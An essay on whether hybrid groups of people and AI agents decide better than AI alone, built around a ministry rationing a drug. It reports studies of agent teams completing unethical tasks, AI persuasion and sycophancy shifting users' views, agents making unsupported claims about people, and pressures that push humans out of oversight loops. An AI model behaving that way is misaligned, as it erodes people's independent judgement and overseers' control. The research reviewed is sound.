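| Basketball, livelier discussions | 26 of 38 | 68% |
| Basketball, quieter discussions | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Basketball, all | 31 of 50 | 62% |
| Baseball, livelier discussions | 18 of 29 | 62% |
| Baseball, quieter discussions | 16 of 30 | 53% |
| Baseball, all | 34 of 59 | 58% |

The counts for livelier and quieter baseball discussions combine the high- and low-confidence forecasts. Livelier discussions went with better forecasts in both sports, but the evidence is weak. If the liveliness of a discussion were unrelated to its forecast's accuracy, a basketball gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about 9 per cent of the time. Even a real association wouldn't prove that talking improved the forecasts, because fans may have more to say about games they understand well.

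The researchers then compared the 68 per cent with Polymarket, a prediction market whose traders picked the right side 54.8 per cent of the time. This comparison favours the groups, because they could leave out their quietest discussions and the market had no equivalent advantage. Their unfiltered 62 per cent is the fairer figure to compare with the market's. The two figures may still not cover exactly the same games, since no whole number of correct picks out of 50 gives 54.8 per cent.

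The groups also outperformed 36 of the 43 individuals who had forecast at least 12 games. This is less impressive than it sounds, because luck matters a lot over 12 games. If all 43 had guessed at random on 12 games each, about eight would have beaten 62 per cent.

The study compares the groups with individuals, bookmakers and a market, but not with a majority vote based on the private forecasts every participant made before the discussion. That comparison would have been more useful. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the 62 per cent came from the conversation or from having 25 to 30 people.

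### Pooling doctors and language models

The best evidence from outside Unanimous AI concerns a simpler kind of hybrid group, whose members don't talk to each other. Zöller and colleagues gave five language models 2,133 written medical cases that doctors had diagnosed on an online platform. A program then combined the doctors' and models' lists of possible diagnoses. Some of the researchers work for the organisation that runs the platform and supplied the data, so they aren't entirely disinterested either, but they have no stake in conversational swarms.

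The program gives each diagnosis 1/r points, where r is its place on a list, multiplies the points by a weight that reflects how accurate the list's source has been, and adds up the results across lists. Suppose two doctors have a weight of 1 each and a model has a weight of 1.5. The first doctor lists lupus and then Lyme disease, the second lists only Lyme disease, and the model lists sarcoidosis and then Lyme disease. Lupus gets 1 point, sarcoidosis gets 1.5, and Lyme disease gets 0.5 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.25, so Lyme disease wins even though only one of the three put it first.

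Groups that combined doctors and models were more accurate than doctors alone or models alone. Adding even one doctor improved every model's results, although four of the five models were better than the average doctor. This happened because doctors and models made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. An individual doctor had listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases.

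Medicine suits this method because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another. When people and models agree, it is therefore a strong sign that they are right. Agreement would be a much weaker sign with only three rationing rules to choose from, because people who make different mistakes can easily end up choosing the same rule.

Unlike the swarm forecasting trials, this study compares hybrid groups with AI alone. But its models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. Adding doctors improved the weakest model most and the strongest model least. If that pattern continues, doctors will add less to today's models, though the study can't show whether they still add anything. The cases were also written for teaching and selected by an editorial board, so the gains might be smaller in a real clinic.

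Rosenberg's chapter cites a study by researchers at Stanford University and Unanimous AI in which small groups of doctors diagnosed chest X-rays with the shared puck. They made 33 per cent fewer errors than with traditional methods. Together with the pooled diagnoses, this suggests that groups of experts can improve on individual experts, with or without conversation. These results don't show how much such groups could add to a current AI.

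Predictions for the 2026 World Cup show why hybrid groups need to be compared with AI alone. Unanimous AI's mixed group of fans and AI agents picked Spain to win. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site, models including Opus 4.8 Max and GPT-5.5 also picked Spain on their own, while others favoured Argentina. A correct pick by the group therefore wouldn't show that it had outperformed those models, and a single tournament couldn't settle the question.

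### When every patient has an agent

So far the agents have mostly helped people who were trying to answer the same question. A hybrid collective could also give each participant their own agent. If 40,000 patients each had an agent arguing for them, the agents might represent their individual needs better than one official could, but they might also interfere with each other.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated users who had to share a scarce resource, and compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent serve everyone. The separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings, even when they could message each other.

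One setting was a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move someone's routine appointment, find that person a new one and notify them. When information about the urgent patients arrived over several calls, teams of agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70.2 per cent of cases and a single agent in 84.6 per cent. With GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 56.9 and 92.6 per cent.

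In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed an urgent patient, at least one agent had learned all the relevant facts by the end, but nobody had made the booking in time, so missing information wasn't the main problem. Letting agents send messages didn't reliably help. When patients gave all their information in one call, Opus 5 teams did better without messages than with them, though the agents could still read shared patient notes.

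In another setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. The best plan required someone to decide which jobs mattered most, and apparently no agent took responsibility for that. A team leader told to favour the most valuable work improved the results considerably.

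The third setting, arranging shared meals and trips, is perhaps the most relevant to surrogate agents, which also speak for people who aren't there. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was almost always delivered to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases, depending on the model, that agent ordered before the message entered its working context. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with the two Claude models. The exact rate is uncertain because another AI identified these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against human ones.

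Some of these failures were easy to fix. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams in the clinic from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent across all scenarios, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent. But the remedy depended on the setting. A team leader helped with the computing budget. Giving one agent sole control of the checkout made almost no difference to the shared orders, which improved when the software made agents read their messages first.

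These results don't transfer directly to Unanimous AI's system, because its surrogate agents serve a single discussion and the matching engine already coordinates them. The simulations also included no people, who might have noticed when an agent ignored them. The findings are a stronger warning against giving each patient a separate agent and expecting a fair allocation to emerge.

Agents can also cooperate well and still reach a worse decision. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in two practical settings. The teams' solutions achieved more but were less ethical, even though developers had trained the individual models to behave ethically. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, warns that agents that seem safe individually may still complete unethical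 or illegal tasks as a group.

This makes it harder to judge whether groups outperform AI alone. If the ministry scored its hybrid collective only on deaths prevented, the collective could improve its score by excluding patients who are expensive to reach, and the ministry would record this as a success.

### What a better test would include

To find out whether a conversational swarm is worth the trouble, researchers would need to give the same questions to several kinds of group:

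| Condition | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| A current AI alone | Whether people add anything |
| A vote among people who haven't talked | The benefit of having many people |
| Small groups that talk but have no links between them | The benefit of conversation |
| The same groups with surrogate agents | The benefit of linking conversations |
| Linked groups with contributor agents | The benefit of AI facts and arguments |

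None of the swarm trials above included all of these, and none compared a swarm with a current AI working alone. In such a comparison, the AI would need the same facts and web access as the group's agents. Otherwise, the group might win only because it had better information.

The test would also need more questions. If a group's true accuracy were 62 per cent, researchers would need roughly 165 basketball games to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the group beat the break-even rate. They would have to decide in advance which forecasts to count. A team with no connection to Unanimous AI should run at least one such trial, because so far the company has helped choose the tasks, the comparisons and the cut-offs.

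Even that trial would leave out questions of fairness, for which the ministry most needs people. Every task above can be scored against a known answer: a count of gumballs, a completed pattern, a final score or a confirmed diagnosis. The ministry could similarly test whether 200 people and their agents forecast deaths better than an AI does, but there is no known answer for which rule is fair. Researchers could check whether a second group of 200 chose the same rule, but the two groups might agree simply because the same AI had given them the same arguments.

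## Does having people in the system carry their values into its decisions?

Nobody can score a group's view on which rationing rule is fair, but Rosenberg gives a reason to trust the group anyway. He argues that because people hold human values and are part of the system, its decisions will express those values. If he is right, the ministry doesn't need a separate standard of fairness to judge its group's decision, because the people in the group have already supplied one.

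People's values can shape a technical system, as the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States shows. In the early 2000s, kidneys were allocated by time on the waiting list and by how many years of life a transplant would add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it took account of medical urgency. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the people affected took part in many rounds of public consultation. The process took 20 years, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the resulting algorithm, which weighs ten variables. Rosenberg's argument needs the stronger claim that people's values shape a system whenever people are part of it.

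### A group can approve what its members reject

Suppose the ministry asks a nurse, a pharmacist and a carer about a plan to post the drug to patients' homes. All three agree that the ministry should approve the plan only if it is both safe and useful.

| | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmacist | No | Yes | No |
| Carer | Yes | No | No |
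| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of them reasons correctly from her own views. Yet a majority thinks the plan is safe, a majority thinks it is useful, and a majority thinks the ministry should reject it, which contradicts the rule they all accept. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the ministry counts votes on the two conditions, it approves a plan that two of the three people oppose.

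Adding a condition can make the result worse. Suppose the plan must also be affordable, and only the nurse doubts that it is. Each person now rejects exactly one condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one. If the ministry approved the plan based on these votes, it would be relying entirely on fairly counted human judgements, even though all three people want the plan rejected.

Changing how votes are counted doesn't solve this. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can accept any consistent set of views from each member, weigh members equally, treat all propositions alike, and always produce complete and consistent group judgements. A group has to give up at least one of these requirements. In practice, groups often give priority to either the conditions or the conclusion.

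Conversation can help, because the carer may persuade the others or change her own mind. Software that measures support for the final options, as in Unanimous AI's sports forecasts, would also reject the plan. The problem returns if an AI agent records that the group considers home delivery safe, useful and affordable, then uses those reasons to approve a similar plan next month without asking anyone.

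### Whose values count?

People also disagree about the conclusion itself. Suppose 90 of the ministry's 200 participants want to treat the sickest first, 60 want to treat the youngest first, and 50 want a lottery. Treating the sickest first has the most support, but if the 60 who favour the youngest would rather have a lottery than treat the sickest first, the lottery wins a vote between those two options by 110 to 90. Either result would express human values, and having people in the system doesn't settle which one the ministry should adopt.

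Many of the people affected are never counted, because some of the 40,000 patients are too ill to join a discussion and some people who will need the drug next year don't know it yet. The 200 could sincerely agree on a rule that happens to suit people like themselves.

In the early 1960s, a dialysis centre in Seattle had far fewer places than patients, so it asked a committee of seven, most of them not doctors, to choose who would get treatment. Life magazine reported in 1962 that the committee considered income, marital status and occupation, among other things. The committee members made the decisions themselves, and those decisions did express their values.

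The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold write that humans are "far from reliably human-friendly". People find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers, so Price and Vold want superintelligent machines to be better than us ethically as well as cognitively. "Human values" can mean the values people have or the ones they ought to have, and putting people in the system secures, at most, the first kind.

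Price and Vold also see a drawback in handing moral decisions to better judges. An AI might allocate health care more fairly than people do, but senior doctors would lose some discretion, and people in general might lose some autonomy. That is a reason to keep people in the loop even if they don't decide especially well. Unlike Rosenberg's reason, it concerns people's freedom rather than the quality of the decisions.

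### When people lack the concepts

Even a kind and representative group may lack the ideas that a decision requires. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* with fables about humans who serve ants. In one, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, as ants might wish, but never study disease, and the colonies die out. In another, the humans may only give the ants information. They can sometimes warn of a predator but can't explain an infection. In a later one, they may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug.

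The humans in these fables respect what the ants care about, and a fungus kills the ants anyway. A superintelligence that acted only on proposals people understood might fail us in the same way. If it acted on proposals nobody understood, people's approval would be little evidence of whether the results fitted their values.

Conitzer accepts that the comparison applies only to an AI as far above us as we are above ants. If people could follow an AI's reasoning with effort and help, they could still contribute usefully. Anyone can understand the ministry's three rules, so the fables don't apply to the choice among them. The fables would matter if an AI proposed a fourth rule that depended on ideas no participant could understand.

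### AI can change the judgement it collects

In a hybrid collective, people form their views while talking to AI agents. Those agents may influence what people conclude, so the values people bring to a decision may not be entirely their own.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. They were more likely to sign than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

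Different instructions worked best for changing people's opinions and for getting signatures. Packing a conversation with facts worked well for changing opinions but had no special effect on signing. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did. An AI can therefore change what people do without changing what they believe. In conversational swarms, software estimates conviction from how people write, so an agent that roused the supporters of a lottery could raise the measured support for it even if nobody changed sides.

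The researchers paid people to have these conversations. AI may have far fewer chances to persuade people in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots looked for natural openings to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. These attempts moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift was about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and answers to the yes-or-no question by 21 points.

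The hidden campaign had little effect partly because basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics, 40 per cent of the targeted users never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, which seems fair for ordinary chatbots.

This result is less reassuring for a hybrid collective, whose members meet to discuss one subject with AI present throughout. A smaller test in the same project is closer to that situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to take either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

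People in a conversational swarm can at least hear one another's objections, which protects them from one slanted agent in one subgroup. It protects them much less if the same slanted model runs every agent, because surrogate agents also select and reword the objections that come from other subgroups.

### Agreement that feels like help

An AI can also distort people's judgement by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law.

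In one experiment from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted their AI more and rated its answers more highly. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain some of the effect.

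If an official rationing treatment asks a sycophantic assistant whether it is right to treat the youngest first, she may come away more certain of her view and less aware of the patients who miss out. Conversational swarms are partly protected against this because the matching engine sends each subgroup arguments against its prevailing opinion.

Experiments show how AI can affect people's judgement, but not how often it does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that weren't really hers, or acting against her own values.

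Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But the risk was greatest on topics where people's values mattered most. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those about society and culture or about health, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

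These figures are approximate because another Claude model did the rating. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and McCain also work at Anthropic, although their findings are not favourable to its product.

The danger for the ministry is that people hand their moral judgement to the AI. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations and found that, where this risk was present, users typically asked whether they or someone else had behaved wrongly and accepted the AI's verdict. They found no case where a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't her own. But their method could detect one only if she said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really shifted might see nothing to complain about.

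Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. Developers who train on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. In a separate test, however, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training did not score such replies much higher or lower than others.

This weakens the argument from presence more than the voting puzzles do. A group that knows about a voting problem can choose a better way to count votes. But if AI has already changed what participants consider fair, even a perfect count of their views will carry some of the AI's influence into the decision.

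### Writing values into the AI

The main alternative is to instil values in the AI itself. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and the model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers. An AI then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and developers use its choices to train the model further.

The constitution for the ministry's AI might forbid ranking patients by income. The AI would apply this rule to all 40,000 patients, including those too ill to speak for themselves, without tiring. The Seattle committee would have made better decisions if it had been bound by such a rule.

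The public can help to write a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result, favouring principles that had support across groups with different opinions. This is a sensible way to find common values, but it works best where people already agree. Most people would accept "treat patients without prejudice", but the ministry needs to decide whether to treat the youngest first, and a principle saying so would probably not make the list.

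In an article for VentureBeat, Rosenberg objects that these methods "promise alignment but cannot predict long-term effectiveness". The worry is reasonable, because a model may behave well in the situations its developers tested and badly in new ones, or later training may weaken what earlier training instilled. People who take part in every decision can notice when something has gone wrong.

But the objection also applies to Rosenberg's own system, which still depends on values instilled in an AI. Its surrogate agents are language models, and participants rely on them to report one another's views faithfully. If the honesty that developers instilled in those models doesn't last, people's values may not get from one subgroup to the next.

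A better reason to keep asking people, from Jain and colleagues, is that human values change. Most people would now reject the Seattle committee's criteria, and an AI trained in 1962 to apply them would be out of date unless someone had revised its constitution. Jain and colleagues also doubt that AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. They argue that people would still have to write the rules even if AI took over rating other AIs' answers.

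### Could a model know better what people want?

Jain and colleagues argue that people are the authority on their own preferences. This holds for what a person wants now, but less clearly for what she would want if she knew the facts and had time to think. A participant with four minutes to discuss rationing may say something she would take back the next day. A model given her broader views might predict her considered preference more accurately than she expressed it.

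This reply is partly convincing. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent messages Claude had drafted for them and immediately regretted it, so what people choose in the moment can differ from what they would endorse. People also have limited attention. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with an AI mediator, people must read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf.

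Someone would have to check the predictions, though. The obvious way is to give a sample of people good information and plenty of time, then compare their conclusions with the model's predictions and with their own hurried answers. If the predictions were closer to those conclusions than the hurried answers were, the ministry would have good reason to take the predictions seriously. But it would still need people for the check, and would have to repeat it as their values changed.

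No such check is possible for choices that people couldn't understand however long they thought. In another of Conitzer's fables, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they understood physics. It concludes that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, since ants who understood the choice would no longer be much like ants. The Council might end up acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

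Even an accurate prediction that 60 per cent of patients would accept a lottery isn't consent, because none of them has had a chance to refuse it or suggest something else. The ministry could use the prediction as a draft and let patients reject it, which would keep some authority with them and take less of their time.

### What happens to minority views?

The Habermas machine is the best-known attempt to combine prediction with consent. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

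In a typical session, about five people each spend a few minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the leading statements. People rank them and write criticisms of the winner. The system then drafts revised statements, and the group votes again.

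The simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. This is good evidence that a model can usefully predict some human preferences. But the model learned from rankings people gave during short sessions, so it predicts their immediate reactions and not necessarily what they would think after long reflection.

How the predicted votes are counted affects how much a minority matters. Suppose four people would rate statement A at 9 out of 10 and the fifth would rate it at 1, while statement B would get four 6s and a 5. A has the higher average, 7.4 compared with 5.8, and four of the five rank it first. A rule that protects the least satisfied person would choose B. An earlier version of the system was tested with both averaging and protecting the least satisfied person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues see having this choice as an advantage, because designers can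 set the rule openly. But someone then makes a moral choice about minorities before the participants write anything.

People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than professional mediators. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference between the two sets of statements in whether they included the minority view.

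The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to their numbers. After participants criticized them, the revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional share. Even so, people chose the revised statement over the original about two times in three.

The participants' own opinions moved the other way, toward the majority position, and groups became less divided. This didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. So the minority view survived better in the group's statement than among its members. That isn't a problem if good arguments changed people's minds, but if they were swayed by a fluent text that presented one position as the group's, the process made them less independent. The researchers found that bias in the AI did not explain the shifts, but ordinary conformity still might.

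*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. On a contested question, the easiest statement to agree on may be one that avoids the disagreement. For example, five people could all endorse "the ministry should treat every patient fairly" and still disagree about who should get the drug.

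AI summaries of large numbers of opinions seem to represent minorities less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on this task, using 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. A trained model scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. On tariffs, scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' than for everyone else. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

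The researchers also used software to identify unusual opinions, which scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

These results don't contradict those from the Habermas machine. One dissenter in a group of five makes up a fifth of it and can criticise the draft, while one in 1,000 is easy to leave out of a summary and may never see it. The two kinds of minority in the study also hardly overlapped. People who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, whereas the opinions that software identified as unusual tended to contain rare reasons, sometimes for common positions. The carer whose father lived far from a hospital fits the second kind. Many participants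 might oppose treating the sickest first, but few would do so because remote patients get tested late, and a summary could include her position but omit her reason for it.

The ministry could show each participant the final statement and ask whether it still contains her view, which would take a minute or two. This check wouldn't reach people who never joined. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They hadn't seen what such a system produces, so some might change their minds after trying it. If the sceptics stayed away, the group would include too few of the people most likely to object to an AI summarising everyone's views.

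## Will people be kept in the loop when leaving them out is faster and cheaper?

Involving people takes time, even when they are willing to take part. The ministry's 200 participants need an evening together, and its official needs her Monday mornings. Without them, the ministry could send the drug to patients sooner and pay fewer salaries. As long as people make its decisions more accurate, including them may well be worth the delay. Once they no longer do, as has happened in chess, the ministry would need another reason to keep them.

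### What a slow step does to a fast process

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has limited value, because the other parts take as long as before. If people's steps take a share h of the original time and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose rationing one batch of the drug takes a ministry 100 hours, 10 of which officials spend reading and deciding. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes 54 minutes. The batch now takes 10.9 hours, about 9 times faster than before. A rival ministry whose AI also does the officials' steps finishes in one hour, 100 times faster than before. However fast the AI becomes, the first ministry still needs at least 10 hours per batch.

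Dividing one time by the other gives the rival's advantage, 1 + h(s − 1), which keeps growing as the AI gets faster.

| Speed-up from AI | Time with officials | Time without them | Officials' share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 hours | 50 hours | 18% |
| 10 times | 19 hours | 10 hours | 53% |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 1 hour | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 hours | 6 minutes | 99% |

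In the first row, removing the officials would save five hours, and few people would think it worth the trouble. In the last row, the officials account for nearly all of the delay, although they work no slower than before. The same calculation works for money if h is the officials' share of the original budget.

The ministry could also catch up without removing anyone. If its officials spent six minutes on each batch instead of ten hours, the batch would take one hour in total, the same as the rival's. Someone would still sign the list, and the ministry could still tell the public that humans decide. Competition may therefore reduce what people do long before it removes them, and outsiders would find that harder to notice than a removal.

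### When the sum misleads

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. With ten teams of officials reviewing different batches, the ministry could finish a batch every hour, although each batch would still take 10.9 hours and the wage bill would rise. It is also much easier to keep people in the loop if they set rules occasionally instead of checking every case. If 200 people spend three hours once a year choosing a rule that covers 50 batches, they add less than four minutes per batch.

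Errors that take a long time to fix can reverse the result. Suppose one batch in ten contains an error that takes 200 hours to fix. The rival then needs 21 hours per batch on average. If the first ministry's officials catch 80 per cent of the errors, its average is 14.9 hours, so keeping them saves time. But if they catch only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the average is 28.2 hours, and the ministry would be faster without them.

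*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that where errors have serious consequences, organisations adopt AI long after its invention. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but much worse in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed. Experiences like this give hospitals a good reason to keep people involved, though that reason weakens as a tool builds a record of reliability.

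Slow work outside the AI also reduces the advantage of leaving people out. If vans need a week to deliver the drug, the whole process takes 178.9 hours with the officials and 169 without them, so the rival is only 6 per cent faster. The pressure to leave people out is greatest where nearly all the work happens on computers and acting first brings a large advantage, as in software, financial trading and some kinds of warfare.

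### Why people turn tools into agents

An oracle leaves every action to people, so its users face this pressure from the start. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the classic argument that such systems are likely to be turned into agents. His "tool AI", which supplies information and never acts, works much like an oracle. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure comes from the people who build and use the tools.

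Branwen argues that an AI which acts by itself will be both more economically valuable and more intelligent than one that waits for people. An agent can choose which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and when to use other software, whereas a tool has to work with whatever people give it. Suppose the ministry's oracle forecasts which patients would benefit from the drug. An agent could detect that test results from the northern hospitals were missing, request them, and make a better forecast. Even an official who only wanted a forecast would have a reason to prefer the agent.

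Branwen claims that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, in which a system learns by trial and reward which actions work. That seems too strong, because a model can acquire much of its ability by predicting existing text and other data, without taking any action. But this gives little reason to expect that models will remain tools, since developers can add a fairly small layer of software that lets a model act. LawZero itself plans to build agents around its Predictor, with safeguards.

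*Tools want to become agents* describes another way people could be left out. Suppose the ministry asks an AI tool for the best plan to distribute the drug with the resources the ministry has. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be better at running deliveries than anyone on the staff, so the best plan could be to put it in charge of them. This could happen even if the tool had no hidden goal of gaining control, and the officials would only be following good advice. They could forbid such plans, but they would knowingly be accepting a worse one.

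The commercial part of the argument has the most support. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, notes that AI companies are making their systems more agent-like because it makes business sense and users want it. Consistent with this, experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approvals more often than newer users did. But the pressure is weaker in some settings. A ministry that asks an oracle for advice once a year has little to gain from letting it act.

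### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over society if many organisations respond to these pressures separately, each replacing people only where that saves time or money. They argue that this could happen even if no AI was openly hostile and AI never made a sudden leap in ability.

The argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. One is that citizens vote and customers choose what to buy. Another is that institutions need people's cooperation, which people can refuse to give. A government needs workers who pay taxes and soldiers who follow orders, and a company needs staff who turn up. If a health ministry adopted a cruel rationing rule, it would need pharmacists, nurses and drivers to carry it out, and some of them would complain to a newspaper or stop work. If AI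 agents did those jobs, the ministry wouldn't need the cooperation of human staff.

The formal powers might not last long on their own. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens who paid little tax. Those companies could spend their profits on lobbying, and AI-written news could influence what voters asked for. Kulveit and colleagues expect such losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another, so defending human influence in only one of these areas may not be enough.

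One objection is that institutions already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and the severely ill. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that most pensioners vote, and so do their working relatives. No society has ever run without workers, so nobody can check what would happen if these protections weakened for everyone at once. States that live on oil are a partial comparison. Norway shares its oil wealth widely and remains a democracy, while rulers of several other oil states answer to their citizens far less. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on what institutions are like before they stop needing people.

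*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different premise of scenarios of this kind, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. If people were losing their incomes, society might become unable or unwilling to keep paying for better AI, and the loss of power could stall partway. It might not reverse, though, because an organisation that has dismissed its experts can't easily get them back.

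Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's abilities. In medicine, for example, AI may well find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. If they are right, people will remain in many loops for a long time because hospitals, courts and regulators change slowly.

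Their argument gives reason to expect that people will stay in the loop for longer, but not that they will stay permanently. Once Kapoor and colleagues have identified a bottleneck, they ask whether it can be reduced, for example by doing some drug testing in computer simulations. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars because the cars are safer than human drivers. These positions are reasonable, but both involve taking people out of a process that currently includes them. Gradual disempowerment could also happen during a slow transformation, since it doesn't depend on speed. Whether people keep their influence would depend on how they used the extra time, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions now.

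### What is happening inside AI companies

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of the pressure to leave people out. They do most of their work on computers and compete intensely, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading ones.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are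 included.

A doubling is roughly what one would expect from Amdahl's law, even at a company whose AI does so much of the work. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, similarly argues that if researchers spend half their time on things other than coding that can't be sped up, even instant coding can at most double their output. His wider conclusions about Anthropic are his own, and others at METR disagree with them.

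*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI is speeding up the researchers. Cotra also works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on discoveries that make better use of that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, discoveries must come about two to three times faster to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power matters as much as labour in making discoveries, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in discoveries, or roughly four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra raises her guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

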